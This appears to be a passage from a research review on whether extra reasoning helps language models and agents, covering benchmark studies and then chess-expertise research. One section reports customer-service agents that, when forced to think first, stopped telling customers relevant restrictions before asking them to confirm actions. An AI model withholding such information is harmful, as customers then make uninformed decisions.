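Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, produced such a curve by making models reason for longer. Whenever a model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait". Without this intervention, the smallest of their three models scored 82.2% on GSM8K, using 385 tokens of reasoning on average. Its score rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000.

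They call the early improvement a mirage. In their account, extra thinking merely makes the model's answers more varied. Picture answers as points on a line, spread around a center with variance $v$, and a reward of width $w$ that peaks at a distance $D$ from that center. The expected reward is

$$R = \frac{e^{-D^2/(2s^2)}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad s^2 = w^2 + v$$

If the typical answer is off target, increasing the spread initially puts more answers near the peak. The expected reward is highest when $s$ equals $D$. Beyond that point, the answers scatter too widely. With $D = 2$ and $w = 1$, the expected reward is 0.054 with no spread, 0.121 at a variance of 3, and 0.103 at a variance of 9.

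The models' answers did become more varied. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its final answer is, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This fits the account but doesn't establish it. The formula gives credit for near misses, whereas a word problem has one right answer, and entropy would also rise if long reasoning confused the model. The study also covers only models with up to 8 billion weights, and it made them keep reasoning past the point where they had learned to stop.

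Ghosal and colleagues' most practical result is that dividing a token budget among independent attempts can work better than using it all on one long attempt. With 16,000 tokens, taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10%, while one long attempt lowered it by about 12%.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested larger models on questions designed to make long reasoning lead to errors. In one experiment, they set the amount of reasoning through the prompt or the effort setting. In another, they had each model answer every question five times without controlling the length, then compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

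Some questions were trivial counting problems padded with irrelevant material. For example, a prompt might contain an apple and an orange, a few statements about probabilities, and a question about the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the traces, the model considers the simple answer and then returns to the distractions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when the length of its reasoning was left to the model. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy rose with a higher effort setting when the irrelevant material was program code.

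Gema and colleagues also worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. Models wrote that they recognized the birthday paradox and began to apply its solution. They had matched the question to the wrong pattern, and their deliberation then carried out the wrong plan. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the puzzles became harder to recognize.

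When Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits, more reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model real examples of students and their grades largely corrected this, presumably because it no longer had to rely only on what seemed plausible.

On logic-grid puzzles, results were mixed when models had a set reasoning budget, and some models improved with more reasoning. Longer answers were clearly less accurate when models chose their own length, but confusion may have caused the length, since a model that gets lost in a puzzle will write more. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning also went with wrong answers on questions about other people's beliefs, which leaves the same doubt about cause. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced those errors, which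 is somewhat better evidence that longer reasoning contributed to them.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their experiments show that long reasoning can do harm, but they were looking for cases where it does, so we can't infer from their results how common such cases are in ordinary use.

### Exact calculations over many steps

If written reasoning is mainly bookkeeping, it matters how much bookkeeping a model can do before it makes a mistake. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles in which they had to rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbors. They measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps that would solve the puzzle. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Accuracy dropped below 50% between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model.

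They explain the drop by an error rate that grows along the way. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, the chance of getting through $d$ steps without a mistake is at most

$$P \le e^{-0.02d - 0.0005d^2}$$

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at its initial 2%, that would take about 35. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model's attention spreads over more and more text, so that it loses hold of the current state of the puzzle. In models they could inspect, wider attention did go with lower accuracy. But both change as a puzzle gets longer, and by their own estimate the spread they measured supplies only about 11% of the growth in error.

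*The Deterministic Horizon* states in a plain-language summary that models grow less accurate as their explanations get longer. The experiment doesn't show this, because it varied the difficulty of the puzzles and left the models free to reason in every condition. When the researchers told models to reason at greater length, accuracy rose by about one point. Telling the models how many swaps the solution needed added 3.6 to 6.9 points. The reasoning models also ran only at medium effort, so they might have done better with more.

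A tool made far more difference. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, models scored 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with a program that searched for the solution. The program was always right, and the remaining errors came from how the models used it. A real tool might help less because it could make mistakes of its own.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning. The researchers gave each model a dictionary in which each word stood for a number, then a list of words, and asked for the total. Each step involves looking up one number and adding it. They measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, could not get past six steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version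 of V3, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

These figures are consistent with the limit of 19 to 31 swaps. To keep a running total, the model has to track only one number, and the list of words specifies exactly what to do. In the swapping puzzle, it has to find the moves itself and track the positions of up to 16 items. Guo and colleagues also did not test GPT-5. We shouldn't expect their limit to hold for other tasks or later models.

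Six steps isn't a firm limit on what a model can do without writing either, because the numbers can be combined in pairs, like the shuffles of cups. The models that failed had probably not learned to do this, and the recent jump in no-CoT ability suggests that newer ones can do more.

Independent attempts worked well for Ghosal and colleagues but helped only marginally here. This is probably because taking the most common answer works if a fair share of the attempts are right, but when a calculation is too long for the model, nearly all of them will go wrong in different places.

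Sinha and colleagues also spread the calculation over a conversation, with one word per turn. When answering directly, every model they tested this way made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations, although most almost always got the first step right. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong totals in the history and checked whether the model correctly added the next number to the total it had been given. Models failed more often when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as prone to this effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning.

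Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed accurate even when all the earlier totals were wrong. Writing out the steps was not enough to explain this, because wrong totals still made ordinary models less accurate when they were prompted to use a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Their traces also never referred to earlier answers, and ordinary models improved when the researchers deleted the history. Part of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring earlier turns, which works in this task only because each turn needs so little of the history.

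### From a single question to an agent

These experiments measure only how well reasoning turns the information in a prompt into an answer. The largest gains that Sprague and colleagues found came from bookkeeping, which a program does better, so an agent that can run code may gain less from a chain of thought than the same model without tools.

An agent's reasoning also affects what information it sees, whereas a reasoning error on a single question spoils one answer and leaves the facts unchanged. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes an agent that settled on a guess while reasoning and then searched for confirmation of it. Without reasoning first, the agent had sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. In another run, the agent convinced itself that a document was inaccessible and never tried to open it.

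Other differences point the opposite way. Agents work through long histories that contain their own mistakes, a condition in which thinking protected the Qwen3 models, and a failed test can expose bad reasoning that would otherwise go uncorrected. Sinha and colleagues add that real tasks allow many possible actions and often more than one correct plan, and that some mistakes are easy to undo, whereas their measure counted any mistake as the end of the task.

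## Experiments on agents: changing how much they reason

Researchers have run the same agents with more and less reasoning on software projects, web research, customer service and games. More reasoning helped in some experiments and hurt in others, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Several experiments also changed other things along with the amount of reasoning, which makes it harder to tell what deliberation contributed.

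### Overthinking and failed software repairs

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models often fail as agents because they think when they should act. The researchers tested 19 models in about 4,000 runs (the paper gives both 4,018 and 3,908) on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents change code to fix real problems from open-source software projects.

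Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the record of each run for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether the repair had worked. The signs of overthinking were planning at length while hardly acting, issuing a chain of actions without waiting for the results, and stopping without checking anything in the environment.

Models with higher average scores fixed fewer problems. Each additional point was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. The fit was close, with $R^2$ values of 0.89 and 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

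Each data point here is a whole model, however, and a weak model may both overthink and program badly. In the two model families that the researchers compared by size, the smaller versions overthought more. The score also overlaps with failure, because an agent that gives up at its first error message gets a high score and leaves the bug in place, however little it thought. The score doesn't measure the amount of reasoning either, since OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model and the judge could see only what o1 did.

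Four experts scored 20 of the runs as a check, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's. That correlation seems to be based on the average scores of only four models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four is enough to produce a correlation of exactly 0.80, so the check is weak.

Cuadron and colleagues also varied o1's reasoning effort setting. The model fixed 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort. It also overthought slightly less at high effort, with an average overthinking score of 2.43 against 2.77. The paper reports this difference as 35%, but the two averages differ by 14%. The low-effort percentages look like counts out of about 100 problems. If the high-effort run was of similar size, the 8-point gap in problems fixed has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. Even so, the result gives no reason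 to think that o1 would have done better by reasoning less.

Even if overthinking is only a symptom of failure, the overthinking score may still be useful for choosing between finished runs. The researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower score. This fixed 27.3% of the problems for $800, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort run. At least one of the two runs succeeded on 32% of the problems, so the score picked the successful run fairly often.

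Changing how o1 called its tools mattered more than changing its reasoning effort. In the runs above, o1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, in a format described in the prompt. With OpenAI's built-in function calling, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that the interface explains the whole improvement. Even so, an agent that appears to overthink may partly be struggling with the format of its tool calls.

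### More effort on one programming task

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compares 90 runs in which agents built the same application from the same detailed specification. The application was an online board where team members post comments and sort them into columns. A human evaluator checked 14 requirements and gave each one 3 points if it worked on the first try, 2 if it worked after a prompt describing the fault, and 1 if it never worked.

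The effort comparison used Claude Opus 4.7 at the settings "High" and "xHigh". Five of 18 runs were perfect on the first try at High, and 16 of 18 at xHigh. The evaluator sent 16 corrective prompts at High and 3 at xHigh. The median cost was 9% to 29% higher at xHigh, depending on the condition. Agents that repaired a fault kept most of the points, so the average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42 and does not reflect most of the improvement.

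Many first-try failures concerned installation and packaging. For example, the application had to run inside a minimal container (a sealed package), but some runs chose a database component that does not compile in one. An agent may know both facts and still fail to connect them, an error that deliberation can plausibly prevent. Giving the agents a tool for viewing and operating the finished interface did not raise the score, but it raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh. The tool could not reveal faults that occur before there is an interface to view.

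It is less clear what the higher setting changed. In the plain condition, with no extra tool or design instructions, all six xHigh runs were perfect, compared with two of six at High. Yet the model wrote a median of about 45,000 tokens at xHigh and 46,000 at High, and worked for about nine minutes at both. Perhaps it used a similar amount of text more effectively at xHigh. With only six runs at each setting, a gap this large in perfect runs would also arise by chance about 6% of the time.

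The advantage of xHigh disappeared when Mehta added a paragraph asking for a polished-looking interface. Only one of the six runs at each setting was perfect. These runs came several weeks after the others and are not included in the headline figures. With them included, 6 of 24 runs were perfect at High and 17 of 24 at xHigh, still a large difference. But the experiment used one application and one evaluator, and the runs were not randomized, so the result is much stronger evidence about this task than about programming in general.

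A comment in an online discussion of METR's time horizons claimed, without giving figures, that reasoning seems to help OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but not Anthropic's. The o1 results agree with the claim about OpenAI, but Opus 4.7's improvement is a counterexample to the claim about Anthropic. On web research, the pattern may even be reversed.

### More effort in web research

In February 2026 the company FutureSearch tested agents on more than 150 web-research tasks, such as finding a dataset, checking a claim or extracting a number. Its *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* covered four models, and its *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* added Claude Sonnet 4.6.

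| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Change in points | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 | $0.24 → $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 | $0.05 → $0.14 |

FutureSearch gives no error bars, but we can estimate them. If each task is simply right or wrong, a score near 50% on 150 tasks has a standard error of about 4.1 points, and the difference between two independent scores has one of about 5.8. Both settings faced the same tasks, which cancels some of the luck. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results at the two settings, the standard error of the difference is

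$$5.8\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.7, a difference must exceed about 6 points to be significant at the usual 95% level, and none does. If it is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 3.6 points, and only Sonnet 4.6's difference exceeds it. Partial credit for incomplete answers would also narrow the margins of error. The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are too uncertain to show that effort hurt their performance.

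GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% at low reasoning effort to 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high. FutureSearch presents this as its most striking pattern, but three scores that differ only by luck will fall in this order one time in six. The company also describes the drop from low to high as 3 points, when it is 1.5.

According to FutureSearch, models with a larger reasoning budget second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources, while their main limitation is finding information. That limitation alone would leave scores flat as reasoning increases, so any real drop must have another cause, such as abandoning a good answer.

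At higher effort, an agent may also search more and so obtain more information. Opus 4.6's estimated time per task rose from 73 to 183 seconds at high effort, while Opus 4.5's fell from 159 to 140. Opus 4.6 may have gained by searching more rather than by thinking better about the same pages. Counts of searches and reasoning tokens at each setting would help to separate these explanations.

### Writing before each action

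Researchers can better isolate the effect of reasoning by keeping the agent program fixed and changing only whether the model writes its thoughts before acting. Shen, Bai and colleagues (*Thinking vs. Doing*, 2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent succeeded on 23.8% of the tasks when it wrote a chain of thought before each action and on 14.8% when it wrote only the action.

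A little reasoning seems to have clearly helped, but the lower figure may be wrong. To two decimals it is 14.76, and the other result, 23.81% of 62 tasks, also comes to 14.76 tasks. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have entered a count of solved tasks in a column of percentages.

Shen and colleagues then compared ways of using more tokens. In one condition, the agent had to "wait and think again" up to four times before acting. It changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly to reorder subtasks, and its success rate leveled off at around 26%. Sampling several possible actions and taking the most common one helped even less.

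The best results came from asking the agent to check again after it had declared a task finished. It changed its decision about a quarter of the time, and success rose to at least 28%. In one run, the agent had stopped because the right address was on the screen. When asked to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and changed it.

Shen and colleagues conclude that interaction works better than longer thinking because each new page brings information, whereas thinking only rearranges what the agent already has. This is consistent with the theory, but the evidence is slight. On 62 tasks, the gap between 26% and 28% is little more than one task. Asking an agent to check again also makes it think again when it would otherwise stop, so the advantage may come partly from when the agent thought. Repeated checking also sometimes led the agent to abandon correct answers, especially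 on map tasks.

### Small agents on GAIA

*Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) compared three amounts of reasoning on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching, calculation and planning. It appears to be another version of the small-agent paper whose failed runs appear in earlier sections. Each Qwen3 model answered 165 questions using web search, code and a "mind map" that stored intermediate findings. The three settings were no reasoning, reasoning only when planning, and reasoning in every role. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

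| Model | No thinking | Planner only | Thinking throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| 4B | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 8B | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| 14B | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| 32B | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Total out of 825 | 137 | 135 | 140 |

Żywot and colleagues conclude that full thinking often reduces accuracy by disrupting tool use, but their totals show no overall harm, since agents that thought throughout got three more answers right than agents that did not think. Results for individual models went in both directions, with no steady trend by size, and chance could often produce differences this small. The 8B and 14B models did best with full thinking, the smallest instruction-tuned model did best with planning alone, and the 32B model did best without thinking.

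Without tools, thinking raised the total from 64 to 79 correct answers, a larger gain than the three answers it added with tools. We would expect this difference if searches, code and stored notes replace some of the reasoning in a chain of thought. However, a gain of 15 answers over five models is uncertain, so it supports this explanation only weakly.

In individual runs, thinking does change what agents do. For one question, the 32B agent had to identify the military unit that the author of a book in a museum photograph had joined in 1813. Without thinking, it found the photograph, then the book, then the author's unit, in three searches. With full thinking, it began searching for the founder of a modern security company instead, and repeated similar searches until it reached the limit of 15 tool calls without answering. The researchers picked such examples from questions where thinking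 changed the outcome, so they illustrate possible failures but don't show how common those failures are.

### Thinking before talking to a customer

A customer-service agent has to get information from a person as well as from its tools. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking interferes with that. In their main experiment, the agent had to call a function named "think" before every reply or tool call. They tested six models on 115 retail and 50 airline cases from a benchmark in which another model plays the customer.

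| Model | Retail: without → with "think" | Airline: without → with "think" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2% → 73.2% | 50.0% → 42.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0% → 68.1% | 58.0% → 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% → 57.9% | 44.0% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% → 37.4% | 58.0% → 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% → 66.4% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% → 53.9% | 34.0% → 18.0% |

Eleven of the twelve scores fell. Many of the drops are small (GPT-5's on the airline tasks amounts to four cases), but luck is unlikely to explain all of them because nearly every score moved in the same direction. All six models also did worse on a third set of tasks, where a phone assistant carries out requests, though four of them dropped by less than one point.

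Li and colleagues attribute the losses to information the agents stopped giving customers. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the other items in the order. The shop could cancel only whole orders. The agent without the thinking step told the customer this, and the customer kept the order. The thinking agent asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, and the customer agreed.

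The researchers used GPT-4.1 to help count such disclosures across runs, and nearly all the models made fewer when they had to think. A person who checked 20 of DeepSeek-V3.1's runs found an average of 47.1 disclosures per run without thinking and 37.8 with it. This could be another case in which putting a problem into words does harm, because the agent settles the matter in its private text and leaves out information the customer needs to make a decision.

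Reduced disclosure does not explain the largest losses well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's long replies fell only from 0.42 to 0.34 per task, which is within the margin of error, yet its success rate fell by 30 points on the retail tasks and 38 on the airline tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's long replies fell much further, from 1.24 to 0.40 per task, but its success rate fell by only 7 points on the retail tasks and rose by 4 on the airline tasks.

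In another version of the experiment, the agents acted through plain text, and the thinking condition added a written thought before each action. Seven of 14 scores rose, five fell and two did not change. Gemini's scores were identical with and without the written thoughts, so its collapse in the first version probably had something to do with having to call a function before doing anything else. Qwen3-30B, however, lost 32 points in retail with written thoughts.

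Li and colleagues also told agents without the thinking step to disclose as much as possible, which raised success by up to 4 points. Disclosure may help those agents, but this result doesn't show whether it would undo the losses that came with thinking.

### Deadlines, word limits and hidden reasoning

The experiment with the "think" function, like some others, changed something besides the amount of deliberation. Some of the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reason before they respond. For them, the baseline was built-in reasoning alone, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a compulsory extra step.

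Agents without a thinking step can still deliberate in other text they write. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models began to write plans as comments in their code. With thinking turned off, the agents in the GAIA study could still store intermediate findings in their mind maps. Small differences between conditions may therefore mean that the reasoning moved elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to count the explanatory text in replies, code and notes as well as the official reasoning tokens.

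Length limits cause a different problem by cutting answers off before they are finished. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) limited three models to 4,096 tokens for each final answer. On GAIA, Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on 164 of 165 questions and left 130 answers incomplete. It got 19 right, one fewer than Qwen3.5-4B, despite writing much more. The researchers take this as a sign that more reasoning brought no benefit, but we cannot know what the model would have answered if it had finished.

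The same small model also chose the tools for all three, averaging 0.93 calls per question. The reasoning that Mia and Amini measured came after the agent had gathered its information and did not affect what it looked up. A model that can reason before choosing a search might benefit more from reasoning, or might waste more of it.

Extra reasoning can similarly lower an agent's score when tasks have deadlines. According to I/D/E's web guide *harness-engineering*, LangChain tested gpt-5.2-codex in February 2026 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 long programming tasks. The agent scored 53.9% with the "xhigh" reasoning setting at every step, and 66.5% with "xhigh" only for planning and final checks and a standard setting in between.

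The guide credits the improvement to removing reasoning while the agent was carrying out its plan. It also lists timeouts as a way for agents to fail. If slow runs ran out of time, the extra reasoning may have led to good decisions that came too late. That is still a loss for anyone who faces the same deadline, as the theory's penalty for thinking implies. But a longer deadline or a faster computer would remove that loss, while neither would fix bad reasoning. The 12.6-point gap is about 11 tasks, so some of it may also be luck.

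### Choosing when to think

LangChain's mixed setting suggests that an agent might do best by reasoning at some steps and not at others. Paglieri and colleagues tested this in two games. In one, the agent explores a network but can see only the part near it. In the other, a simple survival game called Crafter, it gathers materials and makes tools. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan before every action, at fixed intervals of two, four, eight or more actions, or never. They ran each version from 100 different starting points.

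In both games, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. In the network game, agents that planned before every action backtracked most often. The researchers found the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a third, text-based game, although the best interval varied.

Their account applies the value of computation to plans, and it adds instability to the usual costs in tokens and time. For instability, they propose

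$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f \cdot (1 - \bar{Q})$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and $k$ sets the size of the effect. With an average quality of 0.6, planning before every action costs $0.4k$, and planning before every fourth action costs $0.1k$. A mediocre plan that the agent follows for a while can beat a series of mediocre plans that pull in different directions.

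Paglieri and colleagues did not measure $k$ or calculate this cost, so the formula is their hypothesis, which the backtracking supports indirectly. But frequent planning also fills the prompt with text, which they acknowledge could distract the model. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the agent repeat its old plan at every step, which would add text without changing the plan.

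Telling models to plan only when necessary did not work well, because they tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, first on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, then with reinforcement learning. It learned to follow plans for a while and to replace some of them when the situation changed, and it did better than a model trained the same way on actions alone. Without the example games, a model trained to plan during reinforcement learning did worse than one trained only to act.

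When the researchers penalized the trained agent more for each token of planning, it planned less and lost little performance. They suggest that practice had moved some of the planning into the weights, a process Russell and Wefald called compilation. This would explain why written plans add little for a well-practiced agent even if they were valuable while it was learning. With plans from a person, however, the agent collected diamonds, the game's final achievement, which it never did alone.

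Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, used a more direct method to find the steps that are worth more reasoning. They saved an agent's state mid-task, including its history, tools, memory and remaining budget, and started two runs from it. At the next step, one run could reason only briefly and the other could reason at length. Both then followed the same rules to the end, so any lasting difference had to come from that step or from chance later on.

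From such pairs, a small controller learned to predict how much a long allowance would improve the final result ($\hat{Q}$) and how much later work it would save ($\hat{G}$). It then calculated

$$U = \hat{Q} + 0.05\,\hat{G} - p_O O - p_H H$$

and chose long reasoning when $U$ was zero or more. $O$ measures how much of the remaining budget the extra reasoning could use, and $H$ measures how far it would leave the agent short of even brief reasoning at later steps. The prices $p_O$ and $p_H$ come from training. With a budget of 8,192 tokens, 20 steps to go, and a choice between 128 and 1,024 tokens, $O$ is 0.10 and $H$ is zero. With 2,048 tokens and 15 steps left, $O$ rises to 0.41 and $H$ to 0.09, so long reasoning needs a larger expected benefit.

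Yan and colleagues compared the controller with the same agent at a fixed setting to see whether choosing the setting at each step was worthwhile. Gemma 4 31B solved the following numbers of tasks.

| Task type | Tasks | Always short | Always long | Controller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: key-value store | 155 | 115 | 114 | 120 |
| Memory: vector store | 155 | 110 | 116 | 126 |
| Memory: running summary | 155 | 123 | 130 | 126 |
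| Programming | 126 | 86 | 92 | 93 |
| Retail customer service | 40 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 459 | 475 | 477 |

Long reasoning did better than short reasoning on four types of task, tied on retail tasks, and solved one fewer key-value store task. The mathematics gap is the least likely to be due to chance. In that test, the model kept its first answer when reasoning was short and went back to check it when reasoning was long, so the gain came from checking answers to problems that contained everything the model needed.

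The controller's advantage over always reasoning at length is mostly small. It was largest with the vector store, where the controller answered ten more questions correctly, a success rate of 81.3% compared with 74.8%. This depended on the exact prices, since halving them lowered the controller's rate to 72.9% and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. With another model, Phi-4, the controller did slightly worse than either fixed setting. It did learn something about programming tasks, where it solved 93 problems and a controller trained on shuffled results solved 83.

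The paired runs are the closest match to the test that the theory recommends, but Yan and colleagues used only small numbers of them. In one round, ten pairs came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which gpt-oss-120b carried out a user's requests. The short and long runs ended with the same quality in eight of the ten pairs. Some of those ties may be shared failures, since even the full method completed only 31% of AppWorld tasks. Each branch also ran only once. If extra reasoning makes so little difference at most steps, comparing whole runs means detecting the effect of the few steps where it is decisive.

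## Laboratory studies of human experts: recognition against analysis

Yan and colleagues used paired runs to measure the value of one stretch of an agent's reasoning. Psychologists can make a similar measurement with chess players by using a chess program to score both the first move a player mentions and the move the player settles on minutes later. Chess also has a good measure of skill, the Elo rating. Rated players average about 1500, with a standard deviation of 200 points. Class A players are rated 1800 to 2000, masters 2200 to 2400, and grandmasters usually above 2500.

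### What a master takes in within five seconds

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud as they chose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of theirs analyzing bad ones. De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less and had them rebuild it from memory. Masters placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

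Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a class A player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. This master did worse than de Groot's, probably because some of the positions were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions his score rose to 81%, compared with 49% for the class A player and 33% for the beginner.

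The researchers also scattered the pieces from real positions randomly over the board. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players recalled fewer pieces than the beginner had recalled from real games. The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Short-term memory holds only about five to seven items, so someone who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks and argued that a master recognizes them from years of play.

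The timing of the players' hands supported this. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other usually defended each other or stood side by side. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related in these ways not much more often than chance. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were stock formations, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

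The theory wrongly predicted that players with the same short-term memory would recall about the same number of chunks. The master recalled 7.7 per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master may group chunks into larger structures, or may fill gaps by guessing where pieces usually stand. Later research also corrected the result for random boards by showing that experts remember them better than novices do, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains. The 1973 experiment tested each player on only four random positions, too few to reveal a small advantage. The later finding is compatible with the theory, since a random board will sometimes contain a familiar group of pieces by accident.

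Remembering a chess position and finding a good move in it are different abilities, but Chase and Simon believed that both come from practice. They thought practice lets a master see at once what used to take slow reasoning, a process Russell and Wefald would call compilation.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested judgment instead of memory. They showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asked which side stood better and by how much. The players' ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in how far their judgments were from a chess program's. Five seconds leaves little time to calculate, so recognition probably explains most of this relationship. But the players judged crowded positions less accurately than simple ones, which suggests that even recognition takes time and builds up from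 smaller parts.

### How far experts look ahead

De Groot's finding that masters search no more than others needs qualifying. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with players who were already far above average. Studies that included weaker players found modest differences. Gobet's *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* discusses an estimate by Neil Charness that players look about half a ply (a ply is one move by one side) further for every 200 Elo points. By that estimate, a grandmaster at 2550 looks only 1.6 plies further than a class A player at 1900.

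Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave chess players unusually complex positions and found much larger differences between stronger and weaker players than in earlier studies. Stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined more positions, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times as high as in those studies. The same players' memory, and the moves they chose when they had at most ten seconds, fitted theories based on pattern recognition. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that experts use whichever method the position demands. Easier positions would not have revealed the players' ability to search extensively, because a player who can already see the right move has no reason to make the effort.

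Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, used de Groot's procedure to test 22 players on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and everyone searched much faster than the players in older studies. The researchers still found that their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Recognition makes search manageable, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. The crowded positions that Chassy and colleagues used allowed about 40 legal moves each, so following every possibility for four plies would mean examining $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, lines of play. A player who recognizes three moves worth considering at each step has only $3^4 = 81$ lines to examine, but won't search a good move that they fail to recognize.

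van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured both abilities in a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares and try to get four in a row. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, overlooks some of them at random, and then searches ahead from the moves that look best. From the fitted model they could estimate how far ahead a person planned, how often the person overlooked a pattern and how sensibly the person weighed the patterns.

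Thirty people practiced over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. The players got slightly worse at weighing patterns, perhaps because they had sensible ideas about it from the start. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, who started with poorer judgment, all three abilities improved with practice.

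The estimated depths of roughly five to six moves are probably too high, because the model often keeps searching when a person would have stopped. The finding that depth increases with practice is more reliable, since it appeared in several versions of the model. In a separate memory test, experienced players were better at rebuilding exactly the patterns the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore suggest that practice speeds up recognition, which leaves time to evaluate more positions.

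### The first move and the final move

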